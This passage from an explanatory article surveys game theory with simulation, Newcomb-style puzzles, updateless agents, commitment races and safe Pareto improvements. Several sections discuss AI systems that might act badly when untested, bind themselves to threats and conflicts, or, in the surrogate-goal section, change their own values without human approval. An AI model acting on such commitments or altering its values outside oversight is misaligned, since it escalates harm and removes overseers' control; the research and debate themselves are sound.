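Simulation can hurt the row player even when it is voluntary and costs money. For any positive cost c up to 2/3, there is an equilibrium in which the row player simulates half the time and otherwise chooses U, while the column player chooses R with probability 1 − c/2. If the cost is 0.2, the column player chooses R 90% of the time and averages 2, while the row player averages 0.9. The row player would not gain just by giving up simulation, because against this opponent U also earns 0.9 and D only 0.2. To benefit, it would have to convince the column player that it had given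 up simulating.

The original outcome, D against L, is still an equilibrium, so the ability to simulate does not always hurt the row player. But when simulation is free, that outcome is fragile. If there is any chance that the column player will choose R by mistake, the row player does better by simulating than by choosing D outright, and a column player who expects simulation will choose R on purpose. If simulation costs more than 2/3, it is never worthwhile, and the row player is sure to get its payoff of 2. The row player would therefore prefer a high simulation cost, provided that the column player knows the cost.

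In Chicken, the effect depends on which equilibrium the drivers would otherwise have reached. If someone pays Anna to simulate Ben, he drives straight and she swerves, which gives her 1 plus the payment. The payment eliminates the equilibrium in which she gets 4 and the mixed one in which she averages 2. If she already swerved every time because of Ben's reputation, she loses nothing.

In some markets, a small cost of observing the leader can protect a follower more fully. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that when the follower has to pay a little to see the leader's action, many standard games have the same equilibrium payoffs as if nobody could see it. These include the game in which a leading firm sets its output first. The reasoning resembles Bagwell's argument about misread signals. A follower that is certain the leader has made 6 units won't pay to check, and a leader whose output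 nobody checks would rather make fewer. The protection disappears under models of bounded rationality in which players sometimes choose inferior actions. Even with fully rational players, the commitment game is an exception, as the equilibrium at a cost of 0.2 shows.

### When both players lose

The ability to simulate can also destroy a partnership. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, one player invites the other to join a startup, which will earn each of them 100. The invited player then puts their share in an account protected by a four-letter password. The first player can leave the account alone or try one password. If the guess is correct, the first player gets 200 and the partner gets −10. If it is wrong, the first player goes to jail, with a payoff of −999.

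There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation the first player leaves the account alone and both keep their 100. With simulation, the first player can learn the password and get 200 − c, which is more than 100 whenever simulation costs less than 100. The partner foresees this and declines the invitation. Both the first player and the partner would therefore prefer simulation to be too expensive to use.

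However, the two players don't always do best when simulation is prohibitively expensive. Kovařík and colleagues add a second option for the partner, a rigged guessing game in which the first player almost always loses 150 but would win 150 by simulating. Either player can also walk away with nothing. If nobody can simulate, the first player walks away because the partner would choose the rigged game. The partner walks away if simulation is free, because the first player would steal the startup's profits.

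If simulation costs 101, it is worth paying for to avoid being cheated but not to steal the extra 100. In one equilibrium at this cost, the partner nearly always chooses the startup and the first player simulates about a quarter of the time. The first player averages almost 100 and the partner about 75. Some thefts still occur because the first player must decide whether to simulate before knowing which option the partner has chosen, and steals the money if the simulation reveals a password.

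### Where simulation helps

Simulation cannot hurt the simulator in a zero-sum game. Suppose one player picks a number from 1 to 10 and the other tries to guess it. A correct guess wins 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so the guesser loses 0.8 on average. A guesser who can simulate for free always wins. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in every zero-sum game, at any cost of simulation, the simulator gets at least its original equilibrium payoff and the simulated player gets at most theirs. As with other information in zero-sum games, this is because the simulator's original payoff is also its security level, the payoff it can guarantee whatever the other player does. In the commitment game, the row player's security level is only 2/3, well below its equilibrium payoff of 2, so it can end up worse off if the column player changes strategy.

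Simulation can also help both players when they would cooperate if one could trust the other. In the main example from Kovařík and colleagues, a saver with $100,000 considers letting a company's AI system manage it. If the system cooperates, the saver and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, the company takes $150,000 and the saver loses the $100,000. Without simulation, the company would defect, so the saver keeps the money in the bank and neither gains anything.

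The company now shares some of the system's source code, and the saver can pay a programmer $7,000 to find out what it will do. The saver cannot simulate every time at equilibrium. If the company always cooperated for fear of simulation, the saver would stop paying for it, and the company could then defect. Instead, both randomise:

- The company defects with probability d. Compared with trusting blindly, simulating saves the saver $100,000 when the system would have defected and costs $7,000 every time. The two are equally good when 100d = 7, so d is 7 per cent.
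- The saver trusts blindly with probability t. The company gets $25,000 by cooperating and averages 150t thousand by defecting, since a saver who simulates will catch the defection. These are equal when t is one sixth, so the saver simulates five times in six.

The saver gains 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25 thousand dollars on average, and the company gains 25 thousand. If simulating cost $1,000, the saver would still simulate five times in six, but the company would defect only 1 per cent of the time. The equilibrium in which the saver walks away also still exists, because a saver who is sure that the company will defect has no reason to pay a programmer to confirm it.

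Kovařík and colleagues generalise this to any game in which letting the simulated player commit to an action in advance would make both players better off than at every ordinary equilibrium. In such games, setting aside some with ties, if simulation takes few enough resources, there is an equilibrium with simulation that both players prefer to every equilibrium without it. The commitment game doesn't meet this condition because the simulated player, who becomes the leader there too, wants to commit to an action that is bad for the simulator. So before acquiring the ability to simulate another player, a player should ask what the other would do as the leader. Kovařík and colleagues also prove that, for games in general, determining whether simulation introduces an equilibrium that is at least as good for both players is computationally hard. If simulation takes few resources and the payoffs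 contain no coincidences such as ties, a computer can find all the equilibria quickly.

Testing an agent several times gives the simulator more protection against a bad one. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) considers an agent that can act well or badly, and a simulator that may test it repeatedly before dealing with it for real. An agent that acts badly 30 per cent of the time would have only about a 3 per cent chance of passing ten tests. The tests also give an agent with bad aims a reason to act well most of the time, since it might be in a test. The simulator follows a fixed rule in this model and only the agent makes choices, so the model can't show whether a strategic simulator would end up as a follower.

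All these benefits depend on the simulated agent being unable to tell a simulation from the real interaction. Kovařík and colleagues expect this to become harder to ensure as AI agents grow more capable. They also point out that the other party might hand over fake source code or change the code after sharing it.

### Randomness that the simulator cannot predict

The 2023 model assumes that the simulator can foresee even the other player's coin tosses. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, drop this assumption. Their simulator learns only the probability of each of the other player's actions. If a robot uses a random number generator that the simulator can't predict to play rock, paper and scissors equally often, simulating it is useless.

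This change removes the benefit of simulation in the basic trust game. In the 2024 version, a borrower sends a robot to ask for a loan of $100,000. If the robot cooperates, lender and borrower gain $20,000 each, and if it defects, the borrower keeps the lender's $100,000. Simulation costs $2,000. A lender who finds that the robot cooperates 99 per cent of the time will still make the loan, so the borrower has no reason to send a fully cooperative one. The borrower can send a robot that cooperates only five times in six, which reduces the lender's expected gain from lending to zero (20 × 5/6 − 100 × 1/6 = 0, in thousands of dollars).

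Even then, a lender who has already paid $2,000 for the simulation will make the loan, because the money is gone either way, but will not recover that cost. The lender foresees this and never simulates, so the only equilibrium is to refuse the loan. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation cannot give both players a better equilibrium in any game where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting, as long as the simulated player never picks a response when another would be better for both.

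The lender does better when a more cautious option is available. Suppose partial trust earns each side 10 (in thousands of dollars) if the robot cooperates, while if it defects, the lender loses only 25 and the borrower gains that amount. The lender now prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 75/85 of the time, or about 88 per cent. If the robot cooperates less often, a lender who simulates it offers only partial trust, and the borrower loses more from that than it gains from the extra defections.

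At equilibrium, the borrower usually sends the 88 per cent robot and occasionally one that always defects, while the lender either simulates or offers partial trust without simulating. With a simulation cost of 2, the borrower sends the defecting robot 8 per cent of the time and the lender simulates about 31 per cent. The lender gains about 3.4 on average and the borrower about 17.2. Both do better than with no loan, but the borrower gets most of the surplus.

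Simulation can also help when the players have to coordinate on one of several joint projects before the question of trust arises. Kovařík and colleagues show this for games in which the players prefer different projects and the simulated player does badly enough if the other withholds trust. The invited partner can solve the password problem by letting an unpredictable random number generator choose the password. Simulation then reveals nothing useful, and the startup can go ahead. In some games, simulation therefore benefits both players only if it cannot predict everything.

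The other player's randomness can make things worse for a simulator that is already at a disadvantage. If the row player in the commitment game always simulates but learns only probabilities, the column player can choose R just over two thirds of the time and L otherwise. The row player's best response is still U, but the row player now earns an average of about 0.67 instead of 1, while the column player's average payoff rises from 2 to about 2.33.

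### Refusing some unfair demands

A simulator in these models always gives the best response to what it has found. Kovařík and colleagues adopt this assumption in the 2023 paper to exclude threats that a player would not want to carry out, and acknowledge that it limits how widely their results apply. The human's demand for 9 depends entirely on this assumption. One commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* suggests adding randomness to the agent's decisions and checking whether 9 is still the best number to write.

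Simulating the other player need not harm the agent if it randomises in the right way. Suppose the agent answers a 5 with a 5, but answers a 9 with a 1 slightly less than 5/9 of the time and otherwise writes a larger number, which leaves both with nothing. A human who writes 9 then averages slightly less than 5, so they do better by writing 5. The same method works for any demand x above 5 if the agent accepts it with a probability just below 5/x.

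| Human's demand | Agent accepts just under | Agent's average under this policy | Agent's payoff if it always accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 3.33 | 4 |
| 7 | 71% | 2.14 | 3 |
| 8 | 63% | 1.25 | 2 |
| 9 | 56% | 0.56 | 1 |

To the human, this agent looks like the poor predictor that misreads people half the time, but it can still use its ability to predict in other games.

Refusing every demand above 5 would deter greed just as well, but refusing only some of the time wastes less when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. A human who sincerely believes they deserve 6 will still reach an agreement about five times in six, whereas flat refusal would leave both sides with nothing.

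The people in Copenhagen behaved in a roughly similar way, refusing larger demands more often. At the refusal rates Poulsen and Roos recorded, a first player who demanded 65 of the 100 points could expect about 51, barely more than an equal split, and one who demanded 80 could expect only 24.

The policy works only if the agent will follow it and the human knows this. Once the human has written 9, each refusal costs the agent a dollar. An agent that reconsiders then will accept, and a human who expects it to reconsider will write 9. The agent therefore needs a way to stick to a policy it chose beforehand. Updateless agents are meant to do this, but the agent that writes 1 in Soares and Fallenstein's account is also supposed to be updateless. A human who has never heard of the policy will also write 9, and the agent will then average $0.56 instead of $1.

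The same loss occurs with any opponent that does not respond to incentives, such as a program that always demands 9. The agent loses about 0.44 per meeting with such an opponent, compared with accepting. Suppose a fraction f of the agent's opponents are like this, while the rest know its policy and demand whatever gets them the most. Refusing some of the time earns the agent 5(1 − f) + 0.56f on average. If it always accepted, everyone would demand 9 and it would earn 1. Partial refusal is better as long as fewer than nine in ten opponents are unresponsive. For flat refusal, the limit is eight in ten.

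An agent that can simulate its opponents might try to avoid this loss by checking whether they would still demand 9 if its own policy were different, and accepting the demand from those that would. But people could then exploit the agent by sending a program that always demands 9. The exception is safe only when nobody chose the demand in the hope that the agent would give in. Simulation alone may not reveal this, because a program that always demands 9 behaves the same way whatever its author's reason for writing it.

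In Chicken, a simulator has to give up its best response to each of the other player's moves. To make Ben prefer swerving, Anna must keep what he gets on average from driving straight below 3, so when she foresees him driving straight, she can swerve just under three quarters of the time. When she foresees him swerving, she must swerve too, although driving straight would earn her 4 instead of 3. If she drove straight, he would get only 1 by swerving and would do better to drive straight himself. The demand game doesn't require this second sacrifice, because 5 is the best reply to 5.

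Refusing to give way also hurts Anna more as the collision gets worse. If a crash gave each driver a payoff of −100 instead of 0, Anna could deter Ben by driving straight only about once in every 104 times that he did. But if Ben never learned, her average payoff would fall from 1 to about 0.03.

These odds depend on Anna knowing what each outcome is worth to Ben. Suppose he is driving a borrowed car, and a crash leaves him with 2 instead of 0. If Anna swerves three quarters of the time, he gets 3.5 on average by driving straight. He will keep driving straight, and Anna will keep crashing one time in four. To deter him, she would have to swerve less than half the time.

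## Deciding before predicting the other agent

An agent that deters greedy demands by refusing some of them must keep to that policy even after it predicts a demand that it would earn more by accepting. One way to do this is to choose the policy before predicting the other agent. Decision theorists reached this idea through a puzzle in which someone else predicts the agent.

### Newcomb's problem

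An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. The day before, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

Taking both boxes now brings $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the opaque box contains. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it causes, so it recommends taking both. Yet agents who take one box tend to end up with more money. If the predictor is right with probability p about either kind of agent, one-boxers average 1,000,000p dollars and two-boxers average 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p). One-boxers do better once p is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

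An agent that could commit to a choice before the predictor made its prediction would commit to taking one box. Causal decision theory also recommends this, because the commitment can still affect what goes into the box. The dispute is about what an agent should do if it has made no commitment and is already facing the boxes.

### An agent that can compute the prediction

In 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of the problem, known as "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't run the agent's program, so it reasons about the agent in general terms. The agent can run the predictor's whole program and learn whether the million is there. It then treats the contents of the box as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this without knowing the details, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000.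 An agent too slow to run the predictor's program could have reasoned that the prediction would match its choice, taken only the opaque box and left with $1,000,000.

Vladimir Slepnev formalised the problem in 2011. In one formal version, both players are programs that search for mathematical proofs. The predictor uses the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, but considers only proofs up to a certain length. The agent uses Peano arithmetic, a weaker set of axioms about whole numbers, but can search through far longer proofs. It looks first for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then for a proof of $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. The result follows in four steps:

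1. The predictor's search ends after a finite number of steps. The agent has time to follow it to the end, and the record of that run is a proof of what the opaque box contains.
2. If the box is full, the agent can prove that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. This is the first item on its list, so it takes both.
3. If the box is empty, the agent finds no proof that either action leads to $1,001,000 or $1,000,000. It does find a proof that taking both leads to $1,000, so it again takes both.
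4. The agent therefore takes both boxes in either case. The argument for this is short, because it describes the agent's search without repeating it. ZFC can also prove that Peano arithmetic proves nothing false, which rules out the possibility that a false proof misleads the agent. The predictor finds the argument within its limit and leaves the box empty.

The agent can also prove that taking one box yields nothing. This is true, but only because the way the agent decides causes the box to be empty.

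The result changes if the players swap abilities, so that the agent has the stronger axioms and the short search. The agent can no longer run the predictor, but it can prove that the predictor, which has time to run the agent, will predict its choice correctly. It therefore finds a proof that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, finds no proof of $1,001,000, and takes one box. The predictor predicts this and puts the $1,000,000 in the box, so the agent earns a thousand times as much as the one with more computing time.

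### Whether the problem is fair

Some readers object that the predictor has an unfair advantage, because its axioms let it trust the agent's reasoning while the agent has no comparable reason to trust the predictor. Giving the agent the matching axiom would not work, since two systems that each proved the other consistent would both be inconsistent. On this view, an agent with no reason to trust the predictor is right to take both boxes.

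However, the difficulty does not depend on the axioms. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) restates the problem with logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and refine them over time. Given enough time, a logical inductor learns to trust stronger proof systems, so the players differ only in how long they can think. An agent that thinks for longer than the predictor can still work out what is in the box and reason its way to taking both boxes.

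Another complaint is that the predictor punishes an agent for thinking. Drescher's predictor fills the box for any agent, fast or slow, that it can foresee taking one box. It would be unfair if it left the box empty for every agent with a fast processor, because no choice could then earn such an agent the million. The complaint is stronger for an agent that takes one box but reasons for too long for the predictor to follow. If the predictor leaves the box empty whenever it finds no proof that the agent will take one box, this agent gets nothing. Extra computing power is harmless here only if a weaker predictor can still foresee the agent's choice.

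### Choosing a policy before computing

An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything. The standard example is a bet on a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, a stranger asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the stranger pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $450, so an updateless agent pays when the coin lands heads. An agent that reconsiders after heads will refuse, because paying then only loses money, and a stranger who can predict this will never pay it anything.

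A mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even, can replace the coin. The agent can work out this fact itself. If it does so and then decides afresh, it is in the same position as an agent that has seen the coin land. Drescher's agent is also in this position, because it computes the predictor's output, another mathematical fact, before it chooses.

Demski's repair splits the decision into two stages. The agent first runs its logical inductor briefly and uses the resulting beliefs to choose a policy, a rule for turning later beliefs into an action. It then runs the inductor for much longer and applies the policy to its new beliefs. If the first stage is short enough, the predictor has time to follow it and learn which policy the agent has chosen. During the first stage, the agent doesn't yet know what is in the box, and it can see that a policy of taking only that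 box will lead the predictor to fill it.

The agent then does as well as the predictor's rule allows. If the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks the agent is at least 95 per cent likely to take one box, the agent can take one box slightly more than 95 per cent of the time and earn about $1,000,050 on average. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence that the agent will take one box, the agent does best by always taking one box.

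Demski calls this a "dirty trick" because it does not settle how early the agent should choose. If the first stage is too long, the agent learns what it was supposed to decide without knowing, and if it is too short, the agent fixes its policy while its beliefs are still very unreliable. In another of Demski's examples, a creator builds an agent to plant flowers and switches it on only if it will predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. An agent that chooses its policy before it knows that it exists will choose to plant, but one whose starting information already implies its existence has nothing to gain by planting. *Predictable Exploration*, which describes the same two-stage method, suggests adding stages in which the agent decides how to decide, but these would not settle which early stage should have control.

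Demski also thinks that the method fails on a problem called Troll Bridge, whatever the timing. The agent's program makes it try unusual actions now and then as experiments. The agent would gain by crossing a bridge, but a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses only as an experiment. If the agent had a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only as an experiment, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if such a proof exists, its conclusion is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove that a statement is true if it is provable can also prove the statement itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion, though it takes longer to do so if the first stage is shorter, and then stops crossing except to experiment.

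In the demand game, an agent using this method would choose how to answer a demand for 9 before simulating the human, and could settle on partial refusal. That choice depends on the agent's early beliefs about how people respond to such policies. The method also assumes that only the agent chooses early, but the human can do the same.

### The commitment race

When both sides can commit early, each has a reason to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this incentive could lead AI systems into disastrous conflicts. The argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, a narrower use of the word than usual.

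Such agents give in to commitments they have learned about, even when the other side created the danger on purpose. Anna does this when she sees Ben's locked wheel. A reputation for giving in could attract more threats, which is often reason enough to resist in everyday life. But if the stakes are high enough, the present encounter can matter more than future ones.

The same agents will threaten any agent they expect to yield without retaliating. An agent therefore gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to.

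"Before" refers here to each agent's own order of learning and deciding, not to clock time. Each agent learns about the other by observing or reasoning, and yields to any commitments it has discovered by the time it chooses. An agent that understands this may want to commit before it thinks about the other agent at all.

Agents also have a reason to wait, because they will make better commitments when they know more. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to let a pot of money grow or take the larger share and end the game. They do better together by waiting, but each wants to stop just before the other does. Similarly, the race leads agents to commit sooner than they would if nobody could exploit their delay.

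Agents that commit without knowing each other's commitments can end up with incompatible ones. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts as bullying any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could get.

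Suppose the two systems are dividing 100 units of energy. System A can use all of it, but system B can use only 50 units. The Nash solution gives each of them 50, which maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 units and B about 33, two thirds of the most that each could use. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard and B to the Nash standard, their claims add up to about 117 units. Each regards the other as a bully and has bound itself to fight. They would have avoided this conflict if both had adopted the same standard.

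Kokotajlo considers the objection that people rarely make such threats or fight such wars. One reply is that a program can bind itself by changing its code, which is much easier than a lifelong human vow, and can more easily convince others that it has done so. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she couldn't make the threat binding. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against than any person, and they may care less about reputation if they don't expect to meet many powerful agents. Kokotajlo calls the argument's claims strong but "weakly held" and is not certain that the problem is a big one.

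Derek Parfit described a similar case in 1984. Two people share a desert island. One has a bomb and has become someone who always carries out threats, so the other works as their slave. The slave then becomes someone who always ignores threats, which ends the slavery because threats are now pointless. The first person later forgets about this change and threatens to set off the bomb unless the other hands over a coconut. The other refuses, and both die. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to become a person who ignores threats even though ignoring this particular threat is irrational. An updateless agent would disagree that ignoring this threat is irrational.

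In an online discussion of Kokotajlo's argument, one commenter suggests strategic ignorance as a defence. If both drivers in Chicken wear blindfolds, neither gains by locking the wheel, because the other can't see it. But they can still crash, and it is harder to stop an agent from reasoning about its opponent than to block a driver's view.

### Learning and bargaining power

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that updateless agents face an unavoidable trade-off. An agent that lets its action depend on what it learns about another agent can respond well to the other's move, but the other can then steer it. Ignoring that information prevents this steering but risks a conflict the agent could have avoided. Even a little thought about an opponent's incentives counts as learning, so an agent trying to avoid being steered has a reason to commit after almost no thought.

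Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed an early decision theory of this family, replied that Soto had misdescribed updatelessness. An updateless agent learns whatever it likes instead of avoiding information, and then reacts as its earlier self would have wanted, which may mean ignoring what it has learned. Information can therefore harm it only if someone punishes it for having learned something, and someone who would end up worse off by punishing it has little reason to do so. In the demand game, such an agent can simulate the human and still keep to partial refusal, and the human cannot get round this by committing earlier.

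Soto accepts this description of updatelessness but thinks that it moves the problem to an earlier point. The agent still has to decide which information its actions will depend on. If it uses everything it knows to decide this, others can influence the decision through that knowledge, but if it decides without that knowledge, it may choose badly. If it knew exactly what was coming, it could decide case by case. For example, it could resolve to compute the digit of pi if a quiz show host asks for it, but not if a stranger proposes the bet. But agents seldom know in advance which situations they will meet or which facts will matter in them.

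Different early beliefs can therefore lead two well-designed updateless agents into a collision. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that if both refuse to respond to each other's demands, they are back to playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. With the payoffs used for Anna and Ben, suppose each thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to swerve. Driving straight then has an average payoff of 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, and swerving has one of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.2, so both drive straight and get 0. Each followed the policy that looked best before it learned anything, and neither made an error in reasoning, but their starting beliefs could not both be right.

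This also limits partial refusal, which deters only opponents that adjust their demands in response to it. DiGiovanni asks why an agent that refuses to adjust its own demand to others' should expect them to adjust theirs. An opponent could even punish the agent according to how far its idea of a fair split differs from the opponent's own. Soto thinks both sides can make this move for the same reason. Yudkowsky answers that a sensible agent would not play a game in which whoever thinks one level higher wins, and would turn down an opponent that tried. Soto responds that the agent still loses the dollar it could have had.

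People disagree more about how many agents will behave well than about how a good agent should behave. Yudkowsky has said that the refusal policy describes properties a solution should have, and that nobody has yet derived them from first principles. Kokotajlo agrees that agents that deserve to be called "rational" will probably handle these situations well, but is less confident about the agents people will actually build. Wei Dai, who has worked on the problem since 2009, doubts that a good general solution exists even in theory.

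It is also unclear which kind of agent would last longer. Soto compares a fully updateless agent to a gambler who bets everything on an early judgement, and such gamblers tend to go broke. An agent that always responds to what it learns avoids collisions but may gradually lose its resources to agents that exploit it.

### Whether greater intelligence would solve it

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, need not rush to commit. On this account, an agent's main deadline for committing is the moment it learns the other side's commitment by simulating it. Until then, it can think as long as it likes about what a reasonable opponent would accept. Two such agents would each commit to roughly half of what is at stake before simulating each other.

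The proposal also includes a way to keep small mismatches from turning into wars. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie and each commits to take 51 per cent, leaving the other 49. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49 per cent, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. If x is the share each ends up with, then

x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x),

which gives x = 47. The two lose 6 per cent of the pie between them.

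The extra half point is there to deter greed. If an agent destroyed only the excess over 49 per cent, an opponent could safely commit to taking 70. It would get 70 from any agent that asked for only 30, and would still keep 49 against a firmer one.

However, the loss grows quickly with the size of the disagreement. Under the same rule, two agents that each ask for 50 + d per cent end up with 50 − 3d. If both ask for 60, each keeps only 20, and if both ask for 67, nothing is left. When the two systems divide energy, the rule leaves A with about 33 units and B with about 17, so half the energy is lost. That is better than unlimited war, but either system would have done better by accepting the other's standard. A would have received 50 units under B's standard, and B would have received 33 under A's.

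The argument's author soon lost confidence in it. In a note dated 13 April 2025, the author gave it a 75 per cent chance of working, since an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent too accurately while deciding what to commit to. Three days later, the author described what they called a potentially fatal flaw. It resembles the problem with accepting a 9 from programs that would demand it anyway. An agent has a reason to yield to opponents that committed rigidly before they could know it would yield. But if many agents do so, rigid commitment benefits those that adopt it without working out why. The author still thinks the pie rule could stop a small overlap from growing into a disaster.

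DiGiovanni doubts more generally that intelligence will make agents agree. Intelligent agents often converge on the best method for a problem that comes from nature. In bargaining, however, the best method depends on whom an agent expects to meet, and two capable agents with different histories may have learned to expect different opponents. They may also enter important negotiations long before their capabilities peak. And risking a war isn't necessarily a mistake given what each side knew, even if some deal would have been better for both. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, and mainly objects to others being so confident that they will.

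Yudkowsky has also suggested a fallback for agents that disagree about fairness. Each makes a series of offers that become steadily worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. An agent might begin by offering 100 for each, then offer to take 98 and leave the other 99, then to take 96 and leave 98. Two agents with moderately different ideas of fairness will eventually agree, and neither gains by starting from a greedier idea, because the other side never offers it more for doing so.

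But an agent may not want to agree to the fallback. DiGiovanni imagines a misaligned AI that is confident an aligned AI will back down in a fight. If the misaligned AI agrees to the fallback, the aligned AI no longer has to fear a fight and may demand more, so the misaligned AI declines. The aligned AI could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if the other had declined, which nobody can observe directly.

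### Commitments that can be taken back

Another approach is to change the rules for making commitments. Under one proposal, the boomerang protocol, agents would register their commitments with a powerful international body or a shared system such as Ethereum, a public ledger kept by many computers. An agent could withdraw a commitment only within a fixed period after registering it. The name comes from the image of a driver who throws out the steering wheel and has one chance to catch it when it flies back.

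Before its period ends, each agent submits its final decision in scrambled form, which the system can later check but nobody can read. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so an agent that reveals its decision to an opponent will probably lose the commitment. An agent whose period ends later may make its decision depend on that of an agent whose period ends earlier, but not the other way round.

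In the proposal's example, each driver loses 100 in a crash. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 10 and the second loses 20. One second into the game, Alice commits to going straight. Bob does the same a second later, before noticing her commitment. Ordinarily they would crash. Under the protocol, each has a minute to reconsider. Bob submits a decision to withdraw his commitment if Alice keeps hers. She does, so he swerves. She gains 10 and he loses 20, instead of each losing 100.

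Bob has good reason to make his decision conditional on Alice's. She cannot read his decision before hers becomes final, so committing to go straight whatever she does would not influence her. If she withdraws, he still goes straight, and if she doesn't, he avoids the crash. A further rule lets the two improve on this result by sometimes allowing the earlier agent to make its decision depend on the later agent's. Bob could offer to stop his car, declare Alice the braver driver and pay her 1 if she withdraws. She would then get 11 and he would lose only 1.

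The protocol breaks down if agents can commit outside it, as a driver does by throwing away the steering wheel. It would therefore have to be so widely used, or so much more convincing than the alternatives, that few agents would commit any other way. Agents could also cheat through a go-between. Bob could announce his decision publicly and pay a trusted agent to scramble and submit it. Bob himself would never learn the code that proves what was submitted, but people would believe his announcement if they knew the go-between was reliable. He might also ignore an opponent's earlier commitment, accepting a crash now so that future opponents give way to him. Anonymity would prevent this, but it would also stop agents from building a good reputation.

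If Alice can simulate Bob, she can work out whether he will withdraw without reading his scrambled decision, so he again has a reason to be stubborn. Under the protocol, agents also still have a reason to race to register, because the first to do so keeps the better position.

### Making a collision less costly

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, focuses on what happens after agents' commitments conflict. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair. According to the center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early form of the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post.

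A surrogate goal gives a threatener something harmless to threaten. Suppose B threatens to wreck a power plant worth 100 to A unless A hands over 30. A gives in 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise B wrecks the plant. A loses 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 100 = 51 on average. Now suppose A visibly begins to treat the deletion of a worthless file as if it were as bad as losing the plant, and gives in to threats against the file equally often. If deleting the file is easier for B than wrecking the plant, B will threaten the file instead. B still receives 0.7 × 30 = 21 on average, but A now loses only 21, because carrying out the threat destroys nothing of value.

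*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) applies the idea to incompatible demands. Suppose two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource, but each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, so both may make the demand before either sees the other's. In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues described an arrangement that leaves neither side worse off than if it had conceded in full. Here, each would get at least 40 per cent and they would avoid a war. In the energy example, A would get at least 50 units and B at least 33.

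However, an agent may demand more once a collision does less harm. If a collision gave each side what it would have got by conceding, an agent would lose nothing by demanding 90 per cent against an opponent that demanded 50. It would still get 50, and it would get 90 against an opponent that demanded only 10. If both agents reasoned this way and demanded 90, each would get only 10. The agents therefore have to make the same demands as they would if a collision were still as harmful as before, and each has to believe that the other is doing so.

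The agenda gives two ways to make this condition precise. The weaker version requires an agent's demand to be the same whether or not the other side joins the arrangement. The stricter version also requires the demand not to depend on whether the agent expected the other side to join. Under the stricter version, timing would matter. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before setting its demands would still have something at stake when it set them, whereas an agent that sets its demands first might already have raised them by the time it adopts the goal. DiGiovanni has not settled which version is necessary.

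In a discussion of the agenda, one commenter argued that the work is unnecessary because smart agents would avoid such conflicts by refusing unfair threats in the right proportion, leaving nobody a reason to threaten them. DiGiovanni replied that a threatener may have committed itself earlier, when it expected to meet someone with a different policy.

According to the agenda, advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but developers could rule them out by accident. For example, a company might forbid its AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal, even though doing so would be harmless. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult people.

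A suitable arrangement can also be hard to find. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that others can check only afterwards. In some settings they find efficient methods for deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists, but in others the problem is computationally hard.

The Center is also preparing tests of how current models reason about such commitments, described in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026). The tests are meant to detect clear failures, such as a model endorsing a commitment that would needlessly rule out a safe Pareto improvement later. In the agenda, DiGiovanni gives an informal impression that current models help with some conceptual tasks but mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial background material.

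## Simple players against sophisticated players in repeated games

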